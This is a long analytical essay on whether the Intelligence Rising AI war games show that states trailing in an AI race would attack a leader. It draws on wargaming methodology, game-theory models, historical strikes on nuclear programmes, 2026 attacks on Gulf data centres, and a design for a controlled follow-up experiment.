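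It is hard to predict how such worries affect the number of attacks. A player who thinks careless AI development could kill everyone has a reason to bomb a careless leader, and a real defence minister may not share that reason. But the same player may work harder for a treaty.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues fairly answer the complaint that the players were amateurs by pointing out that at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. In at least 25 games, such people were the majority. Unlike most generals, they could judge whether a rival laboratory was close to a breakthrough.

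But deciding whether to start a war is a different skill. In *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), a catalogue of the ways military games fail, Weuve, Perla and colleagues think a former ambassador could acceptably play the American president in a game about reorganising NATO, but a junior naval lieutenant would probably be a bad choice. People who play roles far above their experience tend to concentrate on what they know and miss the wider implications of their decisions. In a game about an AI race, a machine-learning researcher playing the president might think hard about the rival's training run and much less about how an attack would affect alliances.

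Weuve and colleagues also want special preparation for anyone who plays the adversary. Without it, players tend to "mirror image", or assume that the other side thinks as they do. The fact that both the Chinese and the American bloc launched attacks in Intelligence Rising is therefore less reassuring as evidence. If the same kind of people sat on both teams, we would expect them to behave similarly, whatever the two real governments are like. The facilitators noticed that even American players were not good at switching from a Democratic president to a Republican one. They doubt that a player who feels confident in a role necessarily plays it accurately.

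### When an attack in a game should change someone's mind

Even a perfect record of all 43 games would not show how likely real governments are to attack. Estimating that would also require knowing how often players would attack in the games if real governments would not.

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% belief that a trailing government would usually attack a leader about to deploy RTAI. Suppose also that if this is true, attacks have a 90% chance of recurring in a series of games like these. The table shows how strongly the reader should believe this after learning that attacks did recur. The numbers are again only illustrations.

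| Chance that attacks would recur in the games even if real governments would hold back | Belief after seeing the attacks |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 33% |

The games have hardly changed anything in the last row. Running another 43 games with the same rules and the same kind of players wouldn't help much either, because more games would reduce the effect of lucky dice but not of a bias that all the games share.

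If the 80% figure is right and attacks had *not* recurred, the reader's belief should have fallen 12 points, from 30% to 18%. Seeing them recur raised it by only three. Restraint is surprising in a game that makes attacking easy, so it is stronger evidence than an attack. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, quotes the record of an American Cold War game whose designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as low-risk as possible. The players still could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

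To decide which row of the table applies to Intelligence Rising, a reader has to judge how many reasons for attacking the players had that a government would not have.

### Reasons that exist only in a game

Rubel observes that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. Often there is also no local commander to protest when a player puts ships or troops in needless danger. In Cold War naval games, the American side commonly lost amphibious groups because players had left them in exposed positions.

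The absence of real deaths probably matters most for physical attacks. Tecott thinks even a well-designed game leaves a gap between players and policymakers when the real stakes are ruined cities and millions of dead. Some players can partly close that gap. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that many of the people at RAND in the 1950s had fled or lived through the Second World War, and that few of them were cavalier about nuclear war. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games designed by the strategist Thomas Schelling, remarked during the Cuban missile crisis that it showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". Nobody can yet compare games about an RTAI endgame with a real one.

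Rubel also attributes players' aggression to the game's defined end, which leaves them no "tomorrow" to provide for. The best evidence on why officials hold back suggests that this is a serious problem for Intelligence Rising. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied records of American games from 1958 to 1972 in which senior officials faced possible nuclear war. Ludvik reports that in the 26 games Pauly used, players cited deterrence as a reason for not using nuclear weapons in 12 games, practicality in 9, reputation in 8 and ethics in only 3.

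Two of the three common reasons for holding back, fear of retaliation and concern for reputation, matter only if the enemy can still respond and other countries will remember the attack. A team can largely ignore both on the last turn of Intelligence Rising. Suppose a trailing state doubts that RTAI would give the leader a decisive advantage, and would accept losing at most 6% of everything it values in a war, as in the earlier model. If it would lose 2% at once from a real attack and another 8% through retaliation and lost trade over the following years, it should hold back, but a player who counts only the immediate loss should attack.

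A good reply to this objection is that the trailing government also expects little future for itself if it believes the leader is about to gain permanent control over it. Its reputation won't matter much in a world that its rival runs. On that view, the known last turn fairly imitates how the end of an AI race would feel, and removing it would make the game less realistic. But this reply works only for governments that firmly hold that belief, and the game gives every team the same sense of an ending, including teams playing a government that would have had doubts. Real governments also have citizens whom a war could kill the next day, whoever ends up ruling them.

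Boredom is also a plausible explanation for attacks by the side that is behind. Weuve and colleagues warn that bored players may want to "stir things up", and that players who feel they have no control over events generally behave the same way. In an AI race, those are likely to be the players who are behind. A team with no realistic way to catch up has little else to do in the final half hour, and attacking gives it an active part in the game again. Being behind could therefore lead to attacks in the game for reasons unrelated to fear for the state's existence.

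The organisers could roughly check whether boredom caused many of the attacks, using records they may already have. If it did, online games, where players tended to lose interest, should have had more attacks than in-person games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the differences between online and in-person play did not directly affect the stories that emerged. That is weak evidence against boredom, but they don't compare the number of attacks in the two formats.

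### Would officials act like students?

Thirteen of the 43 games come from university courses and student groups. Pauly found that senior American players were much more cautious about nuclear weapons than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. If the same gap exists for AI, students, and perhaps young professionals, attack more readily than a real cabinet would.

Pauly's evidence also has limits. Ludvik questions roughly a quarter of Pauly's judgments on which reason for restraint a record showed. He also points out that restraint is not always surprising. For example, if the crisis in a game about Poland resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, nobody would have expected the United States to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik still thinks the finding that the senior players were more cautious than the students holds.

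Pauly studied nuclear weapons, so that finding should not be applied to every kind of attack. Officials who would never launch a missile may approve a cyber operation that they expect to keep secret, and the advice in RAND's Cyber Surprise games is consistent with this. The comparison with students is therefore a good reason to discount the nuclear strikes and invasions in Intelligence Rising, but a much weaker reason to discount the theft and sabotage.

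### What a game can teach anyway

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that games let political scientists study rare events and topics where evidence is hard to observe. Their argument depends on "ecological validity", or how closely people's behavior under test conditions matches their behavior in the world. In Tecott's summary, they expect games to do better than surveys because players are more immersed, interact with one another, face the consequences of their decisions, and can include people who resemble real decision-makers. Intelligence Rising does well on the first three, but its players included many people who resemble the staff of an AI company and few who resemble a president.

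Rubel calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that a game at its best indicates what could happen and how some causes and effects might be linked. His favourite examples are of players noticing problems that planners ignored. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly showed that an American fleet would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall Islands to relieve the Philippines and defeat Japan, but the US Navy took many years to give up the idea of sailing directly from Hawaii to the Philippines. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, somebody at a Japanese war game asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carriers during their raid on the island. The planners, who were counting on surprise, seem to have ignored the question.

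These stories support the Intelligence Rising facilitators fairly well. A leader who spends ten years on research and neglects security resembles a navy that assumes it will achieve surprise, and one game is enough to expose the mistake. But the stories also benefit from hindsight, because people remember the warnings that came true, and Rubel doesn't count the games whose warnings never did.

Rubel also advises against attaching significance to how often something happens across games. He describes a military organisation that gave a result more weight the more often it came up. In practice it was collecting senior experts' comments, and because the same experts went from game to game, their opinions gained weight through repetition. A study of three facilitators' impressions is worryingly similar, though these three watched the play and had some written records of it. Rubel would prefer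 analysts to work from players' plans and decisions and the umpires' rulings, and to ask what produced each event.

Tecott is more optimistic than Rubel about numbers. She suggests that a well-designed experimental game, repeated many times, should let scholars update their beliefs about the probable effects of one thing on another. Rubel does accept comparisons between games designed to be compared, so the two disagree less than they seem to. Of Bartels's four kinds of policy game, only the one that varies conditions would meet Tecott's standard. Intelligence Rising is closer to the kind that draws out how people picture a problem. Treated as that kind of game, its attacks are good evidence that many people who think about AI for a living, some of whom will advise governments, believe a state might fight to prevent a rival from deploying RTAI.

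Whatever the games are used for, the evidence lacks the players' reasoning. Weuve and colleagues want analysts to concentrate on why players made their decisions, and think games give "issues raised, not lessons learned". Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call the discussion after a game analytically essential because that is where players explain their decisions. Intelligence Rising includes such a discussion, and a record of what attackers said in it could help establish their motives.

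### Which claims survive

The evidence supports the claim that some losing teams repeatedly attacked the leader to stop it from deploying RTAI. This claim could be wrong only if the three people who between them ran every game were all mistaken about a recurring event. Doubts about the games' realism don't affect it, because it is only about what happened in the games. The evidence also supports a modest claim about the world, that intelligent people on the trailing side can think of attacking and find it attractive.

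The evidence doesn't support any figure for how often trailing sides attack, or even the word "often" in the preprint's summary. It also can't show that being behind caused the attacks, because nobody has compared teams that were behind with similar teams that were not. For real governments, the third row of the table seems closer to the truth than the first, at least for physical attacks, because the games' rules rewarded stopping the leader, the players knew roughly when the game would end, and nobody could get hurt. For theft and sabotage, the second row may be more accurate, because real governments already hack one another.

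Gruetzemacher and colleagues call their work a "reflections paper" and state most of these limits themselves. They ask other teams to build and run similar games so that people can compare the results. Their recommendations go further than their methods support. Readers of the full paper have the information they need to discount them, but people who see the claim only in a news report don't.

For some decisions, it is enough to know that an attack is possible. Suppose good security would cost an AI project 1% of its value and prevent a theft that would destroy half of it. The security is worth buying if the chance of such a theft is above 2%, and the games give little reason to think it is lower. If instead the leader could prevent the same loss only by pausing for two years to negotiate, at a cost of 20% of the project's value, the pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of an attack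 were above 40%. Even if real governments behaved exactly like the players, a range of 14% to 74% is too wide to show whether it is.

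## Whether theory and real attacks point the same way

Theories of war give a government that expects to fall permanently behind a reason to use force. But according to the study that examines the question most directly, the leading state is more likely to attack than the trailing one. In the best-known attacks on a rival's weapons programme, the attacker was also the stronger side.

### Four variables and an unexpected attacker

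Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an AI newsletter, quotes the four variables that Burdette and Demelash use to explain preventive wars.

One factor is how large, fast and lasting the shift in power is expected to be. A government has little reason to fight over a technology that spreads slowly through its rival's economy and army, because it has time to catch up. It has much more reason if AI begins to improve itself and the balance of power could change within months.

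Another factor is whether force would work. An attacker might corrupt a training run and delay its rival by a few weeks, or destroy the rival's chip supply and delay it by years. Burdette and Demelash therefore suggest that states spread AGI development across dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that an attacker cannot stop it by hitting a few sites.

Each kind of attack carries its own risks for the attacker. The attack most likely to work may also be the most likely to start a war, so a government may have to choose between a safer operation that achieves little and a decisive one that is too dangerous to carry out.

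The last variable is whether the government thinks it will inevitably face either war with its rival or, once the rival is stronger, demands it can't refuse. A government that expects to fight anyway gives up little by fighting now. An autonomy guarantee would mainly affect this belief.

Burdette and Demelash think preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. Players of Intelligence Rising are close to that position, because a team that builds safe RTAI ends the game in its own favour.

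Even so, they conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

The variables may explain why. A state that already has AGI knows what its AGI can do and may be able to use it to win a war with few losses, whereas a state without AGI has to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast that may be wrong.

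Intelligence Rising could hardly have produced the kind of war that Burdette and Demelash think more likely, in which the leader attacks its pursuers to defend a monopoly on RTAI. The game ends when any team deploys RTAI, so no team ever has a monopoly to defend. This is partly why the facilitators saw trailing sides attack leaders instead.

Under their framework, leaders are more likely to consider an attack if they believe AI may become very powerful, so Clark asks whether experts should tell policymakers that it may. Teaching with the game raises the same question. Gruetzemacher hopes to persuade officials to coordinate, but some might instead conclude that losing the race would be intolerable.

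### Why a race might invite an attack

Katzke and Futerman begin with two beliefs behind the argument that the United States should race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both are true, they argue, China and Russia must see an American project as a threat to their survival, because it could destroy their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. They would have to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, because afterwards, by assumption, they could no longer deter the United States.

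An attack on the United States could also bring nuclear retaliation, which would be as bad as the outcome the attacker feared. Katzke and Futerman reply that retaliation would be uncertain, because the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war, whereas the loss of security would be permanent. A government might gamble that a war begun with a limited attack would stay limited. They think the option of a cyber or conventional attack could make a strike more likely, because the attacker may expect a milder response.

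They allow three exceptions. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, the project might stay secret, or rivals might think they could win the race themselves. They think a project of that size probably couldn't stay secret. The third exception matters more, because a state a few months behind may well prefer to keep racing.

Katzke and Futerman assume, without trying to show, that superintelligence would be decisive. They aim to criticise people who already believe this, and they succeed in showing that such people can't also treat the race as safe. Their argument gives no reason to expect an attack from a government that doubts superintelligence would be decisive.

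*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study the race between the United States and China. In its simplest model, the two countries' economies grow most if both cooperate, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The following invented payoffs have this structure, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
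|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 10, 10 | 1, 12 |
| **United States sabotages** | 12, 1 | 4, 4 |

The United States gains 2 points by sabotaging China if China cooperates, and 3 points if China sabotages too. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries sabotage and each ends up with 4 points instead of the 10 it would have had if both cooperated.

Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising, because countries that will meet again can usually punish each other for cheating. A possible explanation is that a country hopes for a breakthrough that would put it beyond punishment.

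Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he includes growing risks of catastrophe from misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of dangerous systems. The table can illustrate this if we assume that each act of sabotage makes a disaster more likely and so takes 2.5 points from both countries. Sabotaging a cooperative rival then yields 9.5, so neither country gains by starting. But if its rival has started, a country still does slightly better by hitting back, with −1 instead of −1.5. Each will therefore cooperate only if it trusts the other to do so. Katzke and Futerman likewise describe the choice between racing and restraint as a "trust dilemma". If each act takes 4 points from both countries, neither should sabotage, whatever the other does.

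Root's result supports the war games' finding that sabotage is tempting, but not the idea that the trailing side is especially likely to attack, because in a game like this one the leader has as much reason to sabotage as its rival.

An earlier RAND model, presented in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), leaves out attacks. Two equal countries each choose between a careful and an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them gets AGI. Both are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks.

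Their most relevant assumption is that the loser still gains something, because it can adopt AGI after the winner has developed it. If so, starting a war to stop the winner would make little sense unless the winner's advantage was enormous. The facilitators' explanation of attacks depends on the opposite assumption, that a state could lose its independence by coming second. Neither model can show which assumption is right.

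### Reasons to hold back

Nuclear weapons protect the leader from attack, and they may also protect the side that loses the race. Fearon, whose theory explains why a declining state may fight, argues in a chapter of the Perry World House collection that AGI is unlikely to end this protection. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its weapons in an operation it could never fully rehearse. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

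If Fearon is right, China could lose the race and still keep its independence. It would then have much less reason to risk a nuclear war, although his theory allows for wars over lesser losses.

Other writers question whether AGI would bring such a large military advantage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that first-mover advantages in war are easy to overstate, because the other side adapts and even a perfect intelligence would face the usual obstacles to a quick victory. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power. That would require AGI to do useful tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might not always work.

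Karl Mueller of RAND stresses in the Perry World House collection that these arguments restrain a government only if it believes them. A RAND paper listed in Spanish as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* concludes that uncertainty about AGI may push leaders toward attack or toward restraint.

An attack may also gain very little time. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and will add 100 units in the next year, 200 in the year after and 400 in the third year. Without an attack, it would have 200 units after twelve months. If an attack destroys 90 units but leaves chip production untouched, the country reaches 200 units after about seventeen months, a delay of about five months. If the attacker also halves all later production, the delay is about fourteen months, but this requires hitting the factories too, possibly in a third country.

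A five-month delay might be enough if the trailing side is only four months behind. For a state that is years behind, the same attack would start a war and still leave it behind. The facilitators' account leaves out this effect of the gap between the two sides. A state that is close behind has the most to gain from a short delay, but also the best chance of catching up peacefully.

RAND researchers who have considered these dangers are not very alarmed. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues, lists preventive war among the six, according to RAND's summary.

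### Sabotage as a way to keep the peace

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of attack could make the race safer. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. A government that expects this has no reason to make the bid.

The name refers to mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it afterwards. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, also describes the proposal as its analogue. But nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, while sabotage would have to come before the danger was visible, based on intelligence about what a rival's laboratory might soon achieve.

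In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher who doubts the threat is credible also objects that it is unclear what would trigger it and that it would leave great powers ready to act on slight provocation. If analysts assess 20 large training runs a year and wrongly see a bid for dominance in 5% of the harmless ones, they will raise about one false alarm a year. If a real bid comes once a decade, false alarms will outnumber real bids by about ten to one. The researcher would rather rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

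*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also centres on resilience. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whoever wins and however fast AI advances. It conflicts with deterrence by sabotage, because a rival can't credibly threaten data centres that can survive an attack.

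The games provide some evidence on this disagreement. If the threat of sabotage reliably deterred leaders, they would stop short of RTAI and nobody would need to sabotage them. In Intelligence Rising, trailing sides repeatedly sabotaged the leader, so any fear of sabotage did not stop the leader in those games. The leaders may not have expected an attack, since teams that lost their model weights were surprised. A government that had heard an explicit threat might be more careful.

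Secrecy also makes some attacks harder to deter. Mueller divides the ways to avert an attack into making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it and offering the other side something better. Punishment works poorly against a cyber operation or an assassination if nobody can prove who was responsible, so the attacks on an AI project that take the fewest resources are also the hardest to deter.

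### What states did about rivals' nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes offer the closest historical comparison, because they too could give one state a sudden gain in power. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines when states attacked such programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. Both were rare, but they were more likely if the states had already fought each other, if their foreign policies diverged widely, or if the country with the programme was highly autocratic. The United States and China fought each other in Korea and disagree about Taiwan, so the comparison is not especially reassuring.

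The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, the clearest case of a state with a monopoly worth defending. Some American officers and politicians argued for war before the Soviet Union could build a bomb, but President Truman didn't adopt the idea. American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, and the test of August 1949 came as a surprise, which shows that a government can miss the moment when, in theory, it should attack.

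The Soviet Union was behind in that race, and it stole from the American project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, gave Soviet intelligence details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed the American design. The Soviet Union took no military action against the American laboratories, so this case fits the games' finding about theft better than their finding about attacks.

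In 1963 and 1964, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites. American diplomats also raised the idea of joint action with the Soviet government, which showed no interest. One State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the drawbacks and risks of an attack. Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike in September 1964, a month before China's first test.

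Israel did attack, using aircraft to destroy the Osirak reactor in Iraq in June 1981 and a reactor in Syria in September 2007. Prime Minister Menachem Begin justified the 1981 attack as a way to prevent another Holocaust, so a government can act on fear for its people's existence when it is the stronger side. Iraq was already at war with Iran and in no position to retaliate. After the raid it expanded its secret nuclear work, and historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Syria didn't retaliate either, perhaps partly because Israel's silence about the raid made it easier to ignore.

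In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders, and the United States then bombed three of the sites. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. American estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. The strikes did not bring a lasting settlement, and the United States and Israel began a larger war against Iran on 28 February 2026.

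| State considering an attack | Stronger than the target? | Target had nuclear weapons? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States against the Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Yes in nuclear weapons, no in ground forces in Europe | No, until the 1949 test | Held back |
| United States against China, 1963–64 | Yes | No | Held back |
| Israel against Iraq, 1981 | Yes in the air | No | Bombed a reactor |
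| Israel against Syria, 2007 | Yes | No | Bombed a reactor |
| Israel and the United States against Iran, 2025 | Yes | No | Bombed several sites |
| Trailing side in a US–China AI race | Probably not, if China trails | Yes | Unknown |

All the attackers in the table were stronger than their targets in the forces they used, and none of the targets had nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on an American AI project would differ in both respects. The cases are therefore better evidence about attacks by a leader, or by a state that dominates its region, than about attacks by a side that is losing.

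Weaker states have sometimes attacked because they expected their position to get worse. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, when an oil embargo was draining its reserves and the Americans were building a much larger navy. Japanese leaders knew that the United States was stronger, and many doubted that they could win a long war. Being weaker doesn't always stop a government that expects to lose ground by waiting. But Japan was also trying to conquer an empire in Asia, and it didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation.

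### Data centres under fire in the Gulf

An AI race depends on data centres, and both sides attacked them in the 2026 Iran war. Three days after the American and Israeli bombing began, Iran's Revolutionary Guards launched drones at Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain (The Intercept, 2026). *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that the drones hit two centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

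Georgia Tech describes Iran's strikes as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. On 31 March, Iranian state media threatened American companies including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. There were then reports of another drone strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain, and Iranian media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai.

These attacks show that fairly cheap drones can damage a large data centre. They are much weaker evidence of why a losing side in an AI race might use force. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, not competing to build AGI, and the Amazon centres provided cloud services to customers across the Middle East.

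The targets also differed from those an attacker would choose in an AI race. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI models need dense clusters of specialised chips, sometimes more than 100,000, and a single training run may soon need up to a gigawatt of power. Such a site is hard to hide, but the most important ones are not within easy reach of a hostile neighbour. Bisnow, a property news site, reports that the Gulf attacks caused only minor economic disruption. It adds that the main American data centres, in Northern Virginia and Silicon Valley, are far from any current war. To hit them with missiles, China would have to attack the American mainland.

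The Emirates and Bahrain were not parties to the war, and Just Security concludes that Iran began an international armed conflict with each by bombing them. A country that strikes its rival's computers in a third country can thus make another enemy. That risk could protect AI projects that companies place abroad, although it didn't stop Iran.

### A proposal to prepare for strikes

On 3 September 2026 an American analyst publicly discussed attacking a rival, as trailing teams do in the games. Jacob Stokes, deputy director of the Indo-Pacific programme at CNAS and a former national security official in the Obama administration, told an online event that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence would justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project. The measures ranged from diplomacy and spying to attacks on data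 centres, including attacks before China had built AGI. The Chinese news site Guancha reported his remarks in *鲁莽至极* ("Reckless in the extreme", 2026).

Stokes's CNAS report is more cautious than the news coverage, which made it sound like a recommendation to bomb China. None of the nine recommendations in its executive summary is to carry out a strike. The closest is to hold a scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

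But the idea came from Stokes as well as the press. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also considers how a "laggard state" might sabotage the leader's systems, and suggests that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes his warning that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. On this evidence, Stokes wants the government to study strikes as a possible last resort but does not advise launching them.

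He reasons like the players in important respects. He imagines that the United States has fallen behind, considers using force before the leader finishes, and treats hacking as much less provocative than bombing. RAND's Cyber Surprise participants gave similar advice. Stokes also said it has been decades since American intelligence organised itself to steal technological secrets, a practical obstacle that a dice roll can hide.

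The reaction shows the harm such preparations might do. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might use them in future, and warned of war between two nuclear powers. Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report isn't government policy but said that discussing strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. If Chinese officials agree, they could come to believe that conflict is coming anyway, even if the plan is meant only for an emergency. That belief is one of the four variables that make preventive attack more likely.

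### Which of the games' conditions hold in late 2026

The United States leads China in advanced models by only several months, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Stokes cites. Stokes also thinks China could make a sudden breakthrough, for example in robotics. In the terms Katzke and Futerman use, China can still believe that it might win, or at least that it won't be behind for long, which gives it a strong reason to keep racing. That could change quickly if AI starts to do most AI research and a lead of months turns into a much larger gap in capability.

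It is less clear that China sees the race as a contest for survival. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and may never. Policymakers in Washington seem more convinced that winning the race would be decisive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they came to think that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first.

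So the side that is ahead may hold the belief that leads to attacks more firmly than the side that is behind. This is nearly the opposite of what the facilitators describe, and it fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion better. The main action against a rival's AI programme so far also fits this pattern. According to Transformer, American policy came to centre on slowing China by restricting its access to chips. Here the leader is acting against the follower, though through economic pressure that falls far short of an attack.

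The games' condition that there is no credible guarantee of autonomy does seem to hold. The two presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a crisis, one government could use the incident channel to ask the other about a failed data centre before assuming sabotage.

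The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). These accounts don't mention either country promising that, if it gets AGI first, it will let the other keep governing itself.

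## How to design a game that could test the claim

The organisers of Intelligence Rising make a claim about what causes attacks, so a test has to change the supposed cause and keep everything else the same. Suppose two groups of trailing teams face the same leader, with the same weapons and the same odds. If the claim is right, the group whose state is more likely to lose its independence should attack more often.

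To test whether an autonomy guarantee makes teams less likely to attack, the researchers have to decide at random which teams get one. Comparing the existing games by whether teams signed a guarantee can't show this, because teams chose whether to sign, and those that did may have been less inclined to attack anyway.

### What to vary

Researchers could instead vary the size of the leader's lead, or how certain the trailing side is that deployment is near, but the results would be harder to interpret. The size of the lead also affects the trailing team's chance of catching up peacefully, and a team with a vague intelligence report has a reason to wait for a better one, whatever it fears. A guarantee is the best choice for a first experiment because it mainly changes what happens to the trailing state after it has lost.

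Players must be able to rely on the guarantee. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) used a laboratory game with students in Nanjing to measure how much this matters. Two players divide 10 tokens and then another 10. The rising player proposes each split, and the declining player accepts it or fights. Fighting costs each of them 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player has an 80% chance of winning at the first split but only 30% at the second. Fighting at the first split is therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player (0.8 × 20 − 5), while the rising player can offer at most 10 in that split.

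Declining players fought at once in 56.6% of rounds. When the rules bound the rising player to its plan for the second split, this fell to 44.3%. In the ordinary version, rising players also announced a plan but could drop it later, and these announcements had no measurable effect on whether the other player fought. With a smaller shift in power, from 70% to 30%, declining players fought at once in 41.0% of rounds. *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), another set of laboratory experiments, also found that the commitment problem sharply increases conflict.

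In the AI game, the rules should prevent the leader from breaking the guarantee. The other group should also start with a treaty, for example on space debris, so that any goodwill from signing one is the same in both groups. The leader should gain the same trade and influence from RTAI in both groups. The trailing side then always loses something, but it can lose its independence in only one group. Without this precaution, the experiment couldn't separate fear for the state's existence from the more ordinary fear of a worse peace that Fearon describes.

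### Hiding the last turn

A known last turn makes attacking safer. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two language models chose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Attacks ended 65% of games when the models didn't know how many periods there would be, and 100% when they knew there would be exactly ten.

Researchers running a war game could roll a die after every turn from the fourth onwards and stop on a 1 or a 2. Each of those turns would then have a one-in-three chance of being the last, and on average two more would follow it. The researchers would also need to book the room for longer than they expect to use it, so that players couldn't tell from the time that the game was about to end.

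The game should also continue after deployment, so that the leader has time to use its RTAI and a trailing side that attacked has time to face the consequences. Otherwise the guarantee protects players from something that can't happen in the game.

Hiding when the game will end won't necessarily reduce attacks, because a game that may go on for a long time also gives the trailing side longer to live under the leader. Abbink and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tingley in which preventive wars became more common when the future counted for more. Both groups should therefore play under the same stopping rule, and the test should measure the difference between them.

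### Defining an attack, and keeping the judge in the dark

The researchers need to define an attack before the first game. They could count any order by the trailing state or its companies to disable the leader's AI project, or the people, chips and power it depends on, before the leader deploys RTAI. An order would count even if the dice made it fail, but a threat wouldn't. Invasions of Taiwan and thefts would each go in a separate column, because teams can have reasons for them other than stopping the leader.

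Publishing all this in advance stops researchers from choosing the definition that gives the best result. Dong and Huang (2026) did this in *Pre-Analysis Plan* for a later experiment on preventive war and economic sanctions. They measure conflict as the share of rounds in which the declining player rejects the first offer. They also fixed the number of participants (60 per condition), the reasons for excluding anyone and the statistical tests.

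An early plan also gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes before anyone has played. One of Dong and Huang's hypotheses is that the rising player will earn more when its rival can impose sanctions, but their table of expected payoffs gives that player 32 points with sanctions and 35 without.

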